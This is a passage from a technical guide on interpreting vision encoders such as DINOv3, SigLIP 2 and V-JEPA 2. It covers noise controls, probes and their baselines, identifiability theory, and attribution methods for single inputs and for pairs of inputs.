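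Released models differ in many ways, so the researchers also trained two small models that differed only in whether they used the patch-level loss. The model with the loss scored 5.6 points lower on object discovery but was more accurate at classifying images by their nearest neighbours (69.7 per cent against 66.3). Training an existing model for another 20,000 steps without the patch-level loss also weakened the pattern. These experiments are good evidence that the loss is responsible. Lin and colleagues suggest that predicting hidden patches gives a model a strong prior about what patches contain. This fits the results, but they did not test it separately.

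### A noise control

Anyone who can run an encoder can repeat the basic test. In the Python code below, `encode` is a function the reader supplies. It should apply the model's usual preprocessing and return one row per patch, with the same layer and vector type as the analysis.

```python
import numpy as np
rng = np.random.default_rng(0)

def response():
    noise = np.clip(0.5 + 0.2 * rng.standard_normal((448, 448, 3)), 0, 1)
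    F = encode(noise)                 # shape: patches x dimensions
    return F - F.mean(axis=0)

R = [response() for _ in range(8)]
a, b = np.mean(R[:4], axis=0), np.mean(R[4:], axis=0)
recurring = (a * b).sum() / np.mean([(r ** 2).sum() for r in R])
```

The result is near 0 if the response changes completely with the noise, and near 1 if the encoder produces the same pattern every time. For last-layer keys, Lin and colleagues report 0.20 for DINO-B, 0.75 for DINOv2-B and 0.96 for DINOv3-B.

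The next step is to put the noise images through the whole procedure used to make a figure. For a colour map, this means reusing the three directions and the colour scale from the photographs, because refitting them to the noise would produce a different map. A uniform grey image also helps because all its patches are identical, so any differences between their tokens come from position. If an outline or gradient in the photograph's map also appears for noise or plain grey, it isn't evidence that the encoder has recognised anything in the photograph.

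## Training probes and deciding what they show

A feature map shows only the strongest patterns in a representation. To test for a specific property, analysts train a probe to predict it from a frozen encoder's vectors. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the vectors carry information that goes along with the property. Most of the work lies in ruling out other explanations for that success. (A JEPA's prediction error offers an alternative that needs no probe.)

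### The procedure

The analyst first defines the property as a number or a label, such as "distance in metres from the camera to this patch" rather than "understands depth", which is too vague to test. The analyst then finds or makes inputs in which that property varies while everything else stays fixed or varies independently. Ordinary photographs rarely meet this condition. Distant cars look small, for example, so a probe for distance could succeed by measuring size.

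Rendered scenes give more control. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) introduced SVG-World, a set of cartoon scenes that each contain four people and two animals. Twenty numbers control the positions and a few other details. The same numbers can produce an underwater scene or a Western one, and the set has 10,000 scenes in each style.

The analyst then runs every image through the frozen encoder once, stores the vectors and fits a probe to each layer. For a numerical property, the usual choice is ridge regression:

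$$\min_{W,\,b} \; \sum_i \| W f(x_i) + b - y_i \|^2 + \alpha \|W\|^2$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the representation of image $i$, $y_i$ is the property, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the fit penalizes large weights. The score is usually $R^2$, the share of the property's variance that the predictions account for. $R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average.

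Testing should use new conditions as well as new images. If photographs of one mug appear in both the training and the test set, the probe can output the answer it learned for that mug. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) probed 14 frozen encoders, including SigLIP 2, and generally kept all views of an object on the same side of the split. SVG-World allows a harder test, in which a probe trained on one of its two visual styles predicts positions in the other.

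### Four kinds of probe

| Probe | What the analyst fits | What a high score supports, once controls are in place |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Nothing | Distances between vectors reflect the property |
| Linear | One weight per coordinate for each output | A weighted sum of coordinates recovers the property |
| Attentive | Weights that select and combine tokens, plus a classifier | The tokens jointly contain the property, possibly spread over many of them |
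| Multilayer | A small network with hidden layers | The vector contains the property in some form, which may take further computation to extract |

A low score is weaker evidence that an encoder lacks a property than a high score is that it has one. Nearest-neighbour methods miss any property that the encoder stores at a small scale, as TokenCut's failures on DINOv3 showed. A linear probe can miss a property that lies along a curve. Averaging can also hide a property. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* used the mean of the patch tokens and warns that its near-chance scores don't necessarily mean that the information is absent.

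Comparing a linear probe with a larger one on the same vectors can show how accessible a property is. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) probes several encoders for factors that people had annotated in ImageNet photographs, such as pose and background. Adding a hidden layer to the probe raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.03. A linear probe could therefore extract most of what the larger probe could, although errors in the annotations also limit how much any probe can gain.

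Attentive probes need particular care when the property is a relation between tokens. *Multi-View Foundation Models* (2025) describes a probe that uses self-attention to combine several views of an object and predict the orientation of its surfaces in a shared 3D frame. Such a probe could compute part of the alignment between views itself. Using the same probe on every encoder still ranks them fairly, but a high score doesn't show that the encoder had already aligned the views. The paper also matched points between views by nearest neighbour, which tests the vectors without a trained probe.

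### Random labels and selectivity

A probe with enough capacity and training data can learn almost any task from a representation that preserves its input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this capacity directly. They trained probes on representations from ELMo, an early language model, to label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

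| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real task but far better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself.

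A control task for images needs something that recurs, as words do in text. With many photographs of each of 500 objects, an analyst could give every object a random label and test the probe on new photographs of the same objects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, omits the need for recurrence and describes a control task as random labels for inputs. But if every photograph is unique and has its own random label, even a very powerful probe will score at chance on new photographs, so the control will not measure the probe's capacity.

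Training a probe on shuffled labels shows how high its score can get by luck. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* retrained each probe 1,000 times on shuffled answers and marked real scores that exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task used to measure selectivity doesn't resemble language. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control task, so the best solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Its prompt-based probe reached 74 per cent on them, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A representation that identifies each word clearly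 makes random labels easier to learn, whatever the probe. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to run more tests, but it doesn't prove that the probe alone was responsible for the result.

### Description length

Accuracy after training also hides how much data the probe needed. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this by treating the probe as a way to compress labels. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the representations, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits a first block of labels without any compression. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, and they retrain after every block. The total cost in bits is

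$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{B} \; \sum_{j \in \text{block } b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_b(y_j \mid x_j)}$$

where $K$ is the number of possible labels, $n_1$ is the size of the first block, $B$ is the number of blocks, and $q_b(y_j \mid x_j)$ is the probability that a probe trained on all the blocks before block $b$ gives to the correct label of example $j$.

Suppose there are 1,000 images and two equally common labels. Encoding the labels without a probe takes 1,000 bits. If the probe assigns the right label a probability of 0.5 for the first 100 examples and 0.95 after that, the total is 100 + 900 × 0.074, or about 167 bits. If it stays at 0.5 for the first 500 examples instead, the total is about 537 bits. Final accuracy could be the same in both cases, but the property is much easier to learn from the representation in the first case.

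Voita and Titov tested description length on ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's tasks. At the lowest layer, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on the random labels (96.3 per cent) than on the real ones (93.7), a selectivity of −2.6. Yet the real labels had a shorter description length, 173 kilobits against 302 for the random ones. At the next layer, the real labels took 96 kilobits and the random ones 515. Description length also changed little across ten probe settings, whereas comparisons based on accuracy varied with the settings. The method needs only an ordinary probe, retrained on growing subsets of the data, so it transfers easily to image encoders.

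### Untrained encoders, raw pixels and confounds

None of these checks shows that the encoder's training produced the information. An encoder with the same architecture but random weights still passes on much of its input, and raw pixels contain everything the encoder received. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Intuition Vectors from Pretrained Representations Steer Diffusion-Based Reasoning*, used both as controls in a study of visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark. Each puzzle has a hidden rule that turns one coloured grid into another.

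For each pair of grids, the researchers subtracted the CLS token of the first grid from that of the second. They assigned this difference to whichever of 794 puzzles had the nearest average difference, leaving the tested pair out of the average. This nearest-neighbour method requires no fitting, although they chose the layer using separate puzzle sets.

DINOv3 identified the right puzzle 87.2 per cent of the time, compared with 0.13 per cent by chance. But raw pixels, randomly projected to the same number of dimensions, reached 43.9 per cent, and an untrained encoder reached 38.3 per cent. About half the apparent success therefore needs no training. MAE, which is trained with a decoder, scored 86.9 per cent, so the ability doesn't depend on training without one.

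Many ARC puzzles use characteristic colours, and the encoders might have recognised those instead of the rule. Haim and McNamee recoloured every pair independently so that colour no longer identified the puzzle. The two trained encoders still scored between 75.5 and 77.5 per cent. This kind of test, called a confound split, removes or reverses the relationship between the property and an easier cue, then checks whether the score drops.

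On another measure, the trained encoder's differences from the same puzzle pointed in similar directions. The untrained control's differences were just as well aligned, so the alignment is not evidence of learned rules.

*Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) applies the same idea to photographs, probing for the colour an object typically has, such as yellow for a banana. A probe could read this from the visible colour or learn that bananas go with yellow. The researchers removed visible colour cues, which lowered accuracy, and put each class of object entirely in either the training set or the test set.

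### When theory supports a linear probe

An encoder may store a property in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Identifiability theory studies when training guarantees a form that it can. Suppose that hidden factors $z$, such as position and lighting, determine an image $x = g(z)$ through some unknown process $g$. The encoder $f$ maps the image to a representation, which is therefore a function of the factors, $h(z) = f(g(z))$. If $h$ is linear and one-to-one for every optimal solution to the training problem, a linear probe can recover every factor.

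*SplitJEPA* (2026) places recent results on JEPAs in the same line of research as earlier work on contrastive learning, notably a 2021 proof by Zimmermann and colleagues. The basic form of the proof assumes that the factors lie uniformly on a sphere, that the factors of one view follow a particular bell-shaped distribution around those of its matching view, and that no two sets of factors produce the same image. Under these assumptions, and with unlimited negative examples, an encoder that minimises the contrastive loss recovers the factors up to a rotation or reflection.

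Klindt and colleagues extended this kind of result to LeJEPA. They assume independent Gaussian factors and a second view whose factors are

$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}\, \eta$$

where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the views. LeJEPA training brings the representations of the two views together while keeping their distribution Gaussian. The proof splits each output coordinate into a linear part, a quadratic part and so on, with shares of variance $w_1, w_2, \ldots$ that add up to 1. The correlation between the two views is then

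$$w_1 \rho + w_2 \rho^2 + w_3 \rho^3 + \cdots \;\le\; \rho$$

If $\rho = 0.9$, a purely linear coordinate correlates at 0.9 across views, a purely quadratic one at 0.81, and an even mixture at 0.855. Any curvature lowers the correlation, so the best solution is $h(z) = Qz$, where $Q$ is a rotation or reflection.

Klindt and colleagues also proved that, among worlds with independent factors, unchanging statistics and additive noise, only those with Gaussian factors give this guarantee. They illustrated this with images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When the joint angles followed the assumed Gaussian distribution with $\rho = 0.99$, a linear probe recovered them with an $R^2$ of 0.95. When the training pairs were consecutive frames of the arm moving under a controller, the probe recovered one joint's angle with an $R^2$ of 0.71 and failed to recover the other.

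*Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) gives a related theorem for models that predict one representation from earlier ones, even with a nonlinear predictor. The theorem assumes Gaussian prediction errors, among other things, and its guarantee holds up to an affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift).

Latent prediction guarantees much less without such a constraint. *SJEPA* (2026) shows that when prediction is exact, one can apply any invertible function to the encoder's output, even a nonlinear one, and adjust the predictor so that the new pair predicts just as well. *Social-JEPA* (2026) shows the same for linear maps. A linear change of coordinates doesn't affect what a linear probe can recover, but a nonlinear change can make the probe fail. The theorems therefore don't cover V-JEPA 2, which has a flexible predictor and no Gaussian penalty,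 or DINOv3. SigLIP 2's loss is closer to the contrastive case, but nobody can check whether the factors behind internet photographs meet the assumptions.

Even where a guarantee holds, it applies to all the factors together, so a single coordinate can still mix position, lighting and colour after an unknown rotation. *DSReg* (2026) treats recovering individual factors as a separate and stronger goal. A probe needs labels to find the direction for each factor, and the theory doesn't provide them.

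Klindt and colleagues' test on real photographs fits the theory but is inconclusive. On the nine ImageNet factors with enough data, linear probes averaged 67.7 per cent for LeJEPA, 58.9 for a DINO model trained on the same images, and 64.5 for DINOv3. The untrained encoder scored 54.5 and raw pixels 53.3, with chance at 50. But the comparison used LeJEPA's projector output and only the 64 leading directions of the other encoders' CLS tokens, which may have discarded more information from those encoders than from LeJEPA.

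### From 3D awareness to the geometry of DINOv3

El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) tested frozen image encoders for 3D awareness in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*. They divided 3D awareness into two abilities: encoding the 3D structure of a scene, and representing a surface consistently when the camera moves. They used both trained probes and methods that need no training, and found several limitations in the encoders. *SOCO* (2026) extended their tests to more tasks and newer encoders, including DINOv3 and I-JEPA.

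Siméoni and colleagues used the matching part of this approach to compare encoders. Given a point on an object, they looked for the most similar patch token in another view. This found 64.4 per cent of the matches on the NAVI dataset with DINOv3 and 49.4 per cent with SigLIP 2. They took the lower score as a sign that SigLIP 2 lacks 3D awareness. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) also ranks DINOv3 first for stability across viewpoints.

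But matching is a nearest-neighbour test, so SigLIP 2's low score reflects the distances between its tokens more than the information they contain. *Sophon* (2026) reports that linear probes on DINOv2 and the original SigLIP both reach about 85 per cent when classifying spatial direction, with the information concentrated in the middle layers (11 to 20). Spatial direction is an easier property and this SigLIP is an older version, but the result shows why a failure to match points shouldn't be taken as a general absence of spatial information.

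Kutluozen and colleagues fitted linear probes to the 768-coordinate CLS token of DINOv3-B to predict 12 position values in each SVG-World scene. The average $R^2$ was 0.88. An untrained copy of the network reached 0.33 with the same ridge penalty, but 0.66 when they chose the penalty by cross-validation. The fixed penalty had lowered the untrained network's score because its useful features varied less. A fair comparison with an untrained network therefore requires tuning its probe separately.

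Next they reversed the probe and predicted the representation from the 12 positions. If $\hat{f}(z)$ is the best linear prediction of the vector and $\bar{f}$ is the average vector, the score is

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x) - \hat{f}(z)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x) - \bar{f}\|^2}$$

The two directions can give very different scores. Suppose, as an extreme case, that 12 of 768 coordinates store the 12 positions exactly, and the other 756 vary just as much for unrelated reasons. An ordinary linear probe, which predicts the positions from the coordinates, scores a perfect 1. Predicting the coordinates from the positions scores only 12/768, or about 0.016.

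DINOv3's reverse score was 0.18, compared with 0.02 for the untrained network. Twelve factors can't explain more variance than the representation's 12 leading directions do, which puts a ceiling on the score. In the underwater scenes, DINOv3 reached 35 per cent of that ceiling and the untrained network 5 per cent. Position clearly explained more of the variation after training, but most of the variation still reflected something else. Larger DINOv3 models predicted positions more accurately, but position explained a smaller share of the variance in their representations.

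The test across visual styles gave a mixed result. With averaged patch tokens, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles. For the untrained network, it fell from 0.51 to 0.23. Kutluozen and colleagues emphasise that the trained network kept its advantage across styles. That is good evidence that some of the directions are shared, but the predictions were poor in absolute terms. Even after rescaling them to fit the new style, $R^2$ was only 0.16 when transferring one way between styles and 0.31 the other way.

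These results support the claim that DINOv3 has learned to encode position in a way that a linear probe can read, but not that position is one of the main axes along which it organises images. A low reverse score isn't a defect, since a general-purpose encoder has to represent much more than 12 positions.

### A probe that produces symbols

Unlike the other probes, Liu's March 2026 probe of V-JEPA 2 is trained without labels. V-JEPA 2 turned each of 48 short videos into 1,568 tokens. A learned linear map reduced each token from 1,024 numbers to 256, and the probe then replaced it with a symbol, the index of the nearest entry in a learned codebook of eight. Liu assigned each video its most frequent symbol. Liu then compared three pairs of actions, including archery with bowling and marching with archery, and measured the mutual information between symbol and action, which is how much knowing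 one reduces uncertainty about the other.

The paper reports 0.036 to 0.117 bits out of a possible 3. Its summary gives p-values below 0.0001, but the detailed results give 0.00012 for two of the pairs. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if symbol and action were unrelated, and it doesn't measure how large the difference is.

The difference here was small. Symbol 5 was the most common for every action. It covered nearly all the archery videos and about 90 per cent of the bowling videos, with symbol 4 making up the rest. Someone guessing between archery and bowling from the symbol alone would be right about 55 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. For marching and archery, the easiest pair to tell apart, the figure is about 65 per cent.

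The reported units also appear to be wrong. The published frequencies give mutual information of 0.052 and 0.169 bits, but the paper's numbers match these quantities in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The maximum of 3 bits is also misleading, because two equally common actions have only 1 bit of uncertainty. The symbols therefore remove about 5 per cent of the uncertainty for the weaker pairs and 17 per cent for the strongest.

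The p-values are less reliable than they look. Liu acknowledges that the tests treated tokens from one video as independent observations and that the effective sample size is closer to the number of videos, which was only about ten for each action. With ten videos of each action, if one bowling video and no archery videos had symbol 4, Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, would give p = 1. If three marching videos and no archery videos had it, the test would give p = 0.21. With 150 videos of each action, the same 10-percentage-point difference between bowling and archery would give a p-value of about 0.00004.

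Liu argues that the symbols' structure comes entirely from the frozen encoder. This is partly sound, because the encoder can't adapt to the probe, and a probe that never sees the action labels can't memorise them. But the linear map alone has about 262,000 learned weights, and the codebook collapsed under two of the three training settings Liu tried. An earlier version, which averaged the tokens within each time step, showed no significant difference between archery and bowling (p = 0.357). Both versions used the same encoder, so the change in the result came from the probe's design.

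A stronger test would fit the codebook on one set of videos, compare actions in another, and estimate chance by shuffling the action labels between whole videos. It would also need an untrained encoder as a control, and archery and bowling videos with similar backgrounds, since the archery ranges are outdoors and the bowling lanes are indoors.

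## Attributing a representation to parts of the input

If a frozen encoder gives archery and bowling videos different vectors, the difference may come from the people or from the background, and we can't tell which from a probe's score. Attribution can help by scoring the parts of each video, but it explains a single number, so we first have to compute one from the vector.

### Finding a number to explain

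Integrated gradients is a typical attribution method. It starts from a baseline input with little or no content, such as a black image, and moves in small steps towards the real one, measuring at each step how fast the chosen number $g$ changes with each pixel. If $x_i$ is a pixel's real value and $r_i$ its baseline value, the pixel's score is

$$a_i = (x_i - r_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}\big(r + \alpha(x - r)\big)\, d\alpha$$

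The scores of all pixels add up to $g(x) - g(r)$, the difference in $g$ between the image and the baseline. This property is called completeness.

DINOv3 outputs no named number to use as $g$, and explaining every coordinate of its CLS token would produce 4,096 maps. Training an encoder to store separate factors in separate coordinates may not help much. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) examined autoencoders trained this way and found that better separation didn't seem to make the maps for single coordinates easier to interpret.

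They proposed explaining the inner product of two representations instead:

$$g(x') = \langle f(x), f(x') \rangle$$

The representation of the original image, $f(x)$, stays fixed, while $x'$ is the altered image that the attribution method feeds in. The inner product $g(x')$ falls when an alteration shortens $f(x')$ or turns it away from $f(x)$. Most attribution methods can explain $g$ without modification. If the method satisfies completeness, the scores add up to $\|f(x)\|^2 - b_0$, where $b_0$ is a constant that depends on the method. For integrated gradients, $b_0$ is the value of $g$ at the baseline.

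For example, the encoder $f(x) = (x_1, 2x_2)$ maps the input $x = (3, 1)$ to the representation $(3, 2)$, so $g(x') = 3x'_1 + 4x'_2$. Its rates of change are 3 and 4 everywhere. With a baseline of zero, $x_1$ contributes 3 × 3 = 9 and $x_2$ contributes 4 × 1 = 4. These add up to 13, the squared length of $(3, 2)$.

Rotating the representation leaves every inner product unchanged, so the arbitrary choice of axes in training no longer matters. Scale still matters, and the inner product squares it, so the factor of 2 in $f$ became a factor of 4 in $g$. In Littwin and colleagues' linear model, a five-layer JEPA represented one feature about 19 times as strongly as another. If both features had the same size in the input, the stronger one would receive about 360 times the attribution score. An attribution map based on inner products can therefore fail to show a property that would be easy to recover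 with a linear probe.

Gradients are also a source of error in vision transformers. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) describes grid-like patterns in them that come from attention and from dividing the image into patches, and that change little from one image to the next. The method treats the attention weights as constants when it computes the gradient. It computes maps for 50 slightly rotated and noisy copies of the image, rotates each map back, and averages them.

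Wróbel and colleagues compared seven methods on a DINO encoder with a classifier attached, checking how often the highest-scoring location fell on the right object. The results ranged from 29.0 to 51.3 per cent, and DAVE scored highest. Because the methods differed this much on the same class scores from the same model, a single attribution map is weak evidence about an encoder. DAVE can be applied to any single number the model outputs, so it should also work for an inner product, but they tested it on class scores.

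### Hiding parts of the image

Another approach is to hide parts of the image and see how far the representation moves. Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, generate small grids of random zeros and ones, enlarge them into smooth masks and multiply the image by each mask. They then compute the cosine similarity $s$ between the original representation $h$ and the representation $\bar{h}_n$ of each masked image. The importance of pixel $i$ is

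$$\bar{R}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} s(h, \bar{h}_n)\, M_i(n)$$

where $M_i(n)$ is 1 if mask $n$ shows the pixel fully and 0 if it hides it. A pixel scores highly if the representation stays close to the original whenever the pixel is visible.

A region can score above zero on this measure even if it has no effect on the representation. Suppose an image has two regions, A and B, and each mask shows each region independently with probability 0.5. The similarity is 1 when A is visible and 0.4 when it is hidden, and B makes no difference. A's importance is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. B's is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, where 0.7 is the average similarity when B is visible. Only the difference between the regions' scores is therefore meaningful. To make irrelevant regions score zero, an analyst can take the average similarity when a region is visible and subtract the average when it is hidden, which gives 0.6 for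 A and 0 for B.

RELAX also estimates the uncertainty of each score from the spread of the similarities. In one photograph with two birds, three encoders all emphasised the bird in front with low uncertainty but disagreed about the one in the background. The published formula measures the spread around $\bar{R}_i$, which is too low because the hidden cases count as zeros. In the example above, the similarity is always 1 when A is visible, so A should have no uncertainty, but the formula gives it 0.125, more than B's 0.106. Using the average over only the masks that show the region gives 0 for A and 0.09 for B.

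The number of masks needs care too. Wickstrøm and colleagues use 3,000 and state that this keeps the error of a pixel's importance below 0.01 with a probability of 0.99. Their own bound for an error of $t$ with failure probability $\delta$ is

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}$$

which requires about 26,500 masks for that precision. With 3,000, it guarantees only an error below 0.03. The bound also assumes that similarities lie between 0 and 1. This holds for the networks they had in mind, whose outputs are never negative, but a vision transformer can produce negative similarities, and the same guarantee then takes four times as many masks. Typical errors are smaller than these worst cases, and *REPEAT* (2024), which builds on RELAX to improve its uncertainty estimates, derives a bound that needs fewer masks. The simplest check is to compute the map twice with different random masks and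 compare.

More masks don't help if the encoder responds to the masking itself. A half-blacked-out photograph is unlike anything in most training sets. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge this difference but saw no effect on their explanations. Newer encoders may be more sensitive to it. DINOv2's outlier tokens tend to form on patches that look like their neighbours, and a blacked-out area consists entirely of such patches. An analyst can test for this by filling the hidden areas with a blurred copy of the image instead of black. Repeating the analysis on an untrained copy of the encoder is also worthwhile, as it is with probes.

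### Similar to what, and compared with what?

Label-free importance and RELAX both compare an image with itself. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022) give two objections in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*. First, analysts often want to know why an image resembles other images, such as photographs of dogs. Second, the altered representation can approach the original "from any direction", and some directions may be meaningless. A region might score highly because it makes a dog photograph more like itself and less like random noise, and the analyst would learn little about dogs from that score.

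Their method, COCOA, asks the user for two sets of images: a corpus $C$ and a foil $F$ to contrast with it. The number to explain is the average similarity to the corpus minus the average similarity to the foil:

$$g(x') = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} s\big(f(x'), f(c)\big) - \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{v \in F} s\big(f(x'), f(v)\big)$$

Suppose a photograph of a dog has an average similarity of 0.7 to other dogs and 0.5 to cats, so $g$ is 0.2. If hiding the muzzle lowers the first similarity to 0.6 and doesn't change the second, $g$ falls to 0.1. If hiding the fur lowers both by 0.1, $g$ stays the same. RELAX could still give the fur a high score because hiding it changes the representation, even though the fur doesn't distinguish this dog from a cat.

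Lin, Chen and colleagues tested the scores by starting from a blurred photograph and restoring the highest-scoring pixels first. They used a linear classifier on the representation to measure the probability of the corpus class as pixels were restored, and recorded the area under the resulting curve, which is larger when the probability rises sooner. For SimCLR with integrated gradients, COCOA reached 0.422, compared with 0.362 for explaining the photograph's similarity to itself. For SimSiam, an encoder trained without negative examples, COCOA did slightly worse on this test (0.386 against 0.403) but better when the important pixels were removed first. These comparisons favour COCOA somewhat, because the test measures the probability of the corpus class and only COCOA is given examples of that class.

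The method doesn't need much data. Corpora of 20 or more images gave similar results, and even a single image could work well. For CLIP, a caption can replace the corpus, and Lin, Chen and colleagues used this to locate named objects in photographs.

COCOA's target also equals the inner product of the image's normalised representation and a fixed direction, which runs from the average foil to the average corpus image. The method is therefore in effect a simple linear probe followed by an attribution map, and it has the same problems with confounds as the probe. If the dogs in the corpus are on grass and the cats in the foil are on sofas, the map may highlight grass. The analyst may then notice the confound, which they could not do from a probe's accuracy alone.

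### Why similarity needs scores for pairs

Many applications of encoders depend on the similarity between two inputs, for example when a search engine finds photographs like the one a user uploaded. Scoring the parts of each photograph separately doesn't show which parts were matched with each other. Suppose two photographs each show a dog and a cat, and their similarity is 10. One encoder gets 5 from matching the dogs and 5 from matching the cats. Another gets 5 from matching the first dog with the second cat and 5 from matching the first cat with the second dog. Each animal gets a score of 5 with either encoder, so the scores don't reveal that the second encoder confused the species.

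*Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) explains why attributing similarity requires a score for every pair of parts, one from each input. Computing similarity multiplies the two representations together, so what a part of one input contributes depends on what is in the other.

Opitz and colleagues warn against treating an alignment between the closest final tokens of two inputs as an explanation, because by the last layer each token contains information from other tokens. They discuss words, but the problem applies equally to image patches. The token for a patch of sky may match well because it stores information about the whole photograph, as the outlier tokens in DINOv2 do.

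BiLRP traces the similarity back to the input itself. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, built it from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the value of one output coordinate and divides it among the neurons of the layer below in proportion to their contributions, and so on down to the pixels. BiLRP runs LRP for each of the $h$ coordinates in each image, then multiplies and adds the results:

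$$R_{ii'} = \sum_{m=1}^{h} R_i^{(m)}(x)\; R_{i'}^{(m)}(x')$$

where $R_i^{(m)}(x)$ is the share of coordinate $m$ that LRP assigns to pixel $i$. For the small encoder $f(x) = (x_1, 2x_2)$, take the inputs $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$. Their representations are $(3, 2)$ and $(1, 4)$. The pair of first inputs receives 3 × 1 = 3, the pair of second inputs receives 2 × 4 = 8, and the mixed pairs receive nothing. The total is 11, the inner product of the two representations.

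In general, the scores are guaranteed to add up to the similarity only in networks that use a simple activation function (ReLU) and have no bias terms. Most encoders don't meet these conditions, so an analyst should report the difference between the sum of the scores and the similarity. The method also takes a lot of computation, since a representation with 4,096 coordinates requires 8,192 LRP runs per pair of images. Eberle and colleagues reduce the number of runs by first projecting the representation to fewer dimensions.

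BiLRP was tested on a similarity function written by hand, so the pairs of inputs that mattered were known. A neural network was trained to reproduce the function exactly, and BiLRP recovered the right pairs better than a simpler method based on second derivatives. This kind of test is rare because nobody knows the right explanation for a real encoder.

Integrated Jacobians extend integrated gradients to pairs. A Jacobian is the table of how fast each output coordinate changes with each input. If $\bar{J}$ is its average along the path from a reference input $r$ to $x$, then $f(x) - f(r) = \bar{J}(x - r)$. Multiplying this by the same expression for the second input gives

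$$\big\langle f(x) - f(r),\; f(x') - f(r') \big\rangle = \sum_{i,i'} (x - r)_i \, \big[\bar{J}^\top \bar{J}'\big]_{ii'} \, (x' - r')_{i'}$$

and each term of the sum is the score of one pair. The total equals the similarity only if the references have representations of zero, which isn't usually true of a downloaded model. Opitz and colleagues describe an exact version that requires fine-tuning the encoder, and an approximate one that works without it. In one example with two sentences, the exact version used 50 steps and missed the similarity of 0.618 by only 0.001. But fine-tuning changes the encoder, so the explanation is exact for a slightly different model from the one the analyst started with.

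Both methods need access to the network's internals. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, need only its similarity scores. They hide random sets of image patches and caption words, record the similarity each time, and fit a formula that predicts it from the set $M$ of visible parts:

$$\hat{\nu}(M) = e_0 + \sum_{i \in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq M} e_{ij}$$

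The coefficient $e_{ij}$ is the extra similarity when parts $i$ and $j$ are visible together. The user sets the probability $p$ that each part is visible. A value such as 0.7 keeps most of the input visible, which makes the masked images less unfamiliar to the encoder.

An image of 196 patches and a caption of 30 words or word fragments have 25,425 pairs, so the fit needs many similarities. CLIP and SigLIP 2 encode images and captions separately, so a thousand masked images and a thousand masked captions yield a million similarities from only 2,000 encoder passes. The same saving would apply to two photographs and an image-only encoder.

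### Testing pairwise explanations

The 2025 paper uses three tests of faithfulness. One checks whether the fitted formula ranks masked inputs in the same order as the encoder. Existing methods reached a rank correlation of only about 0.5. Another test adds or removes parts of the input in order of estimated importance, as in the test of COCOA, but accounts for interactions between parts when choosing which to add or remove.

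The third test, the pointing game, combines four labelled photographs into a grid and pairs it with a caption that names between one and four of the objects. An explanation scores well if it links each word to the right photograph, and a random one scores 0.25. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) uses the same test for a new family of methods. These methods take an existing method that scores single patches and measure how much a patch's score changes, on average, when a word is added to the caption. That average is the word's influence on the patch. The table shows the paper's results for a mid-sized CLIP model.

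| Method | One object named | Four objects named |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, single parts | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| Attention, extended to pairs | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Grad-ECLIP (gradients), single parts | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Grad-ECLIP, extended to pairs | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Banzhaf interactions | 0.76 | 0.79 |
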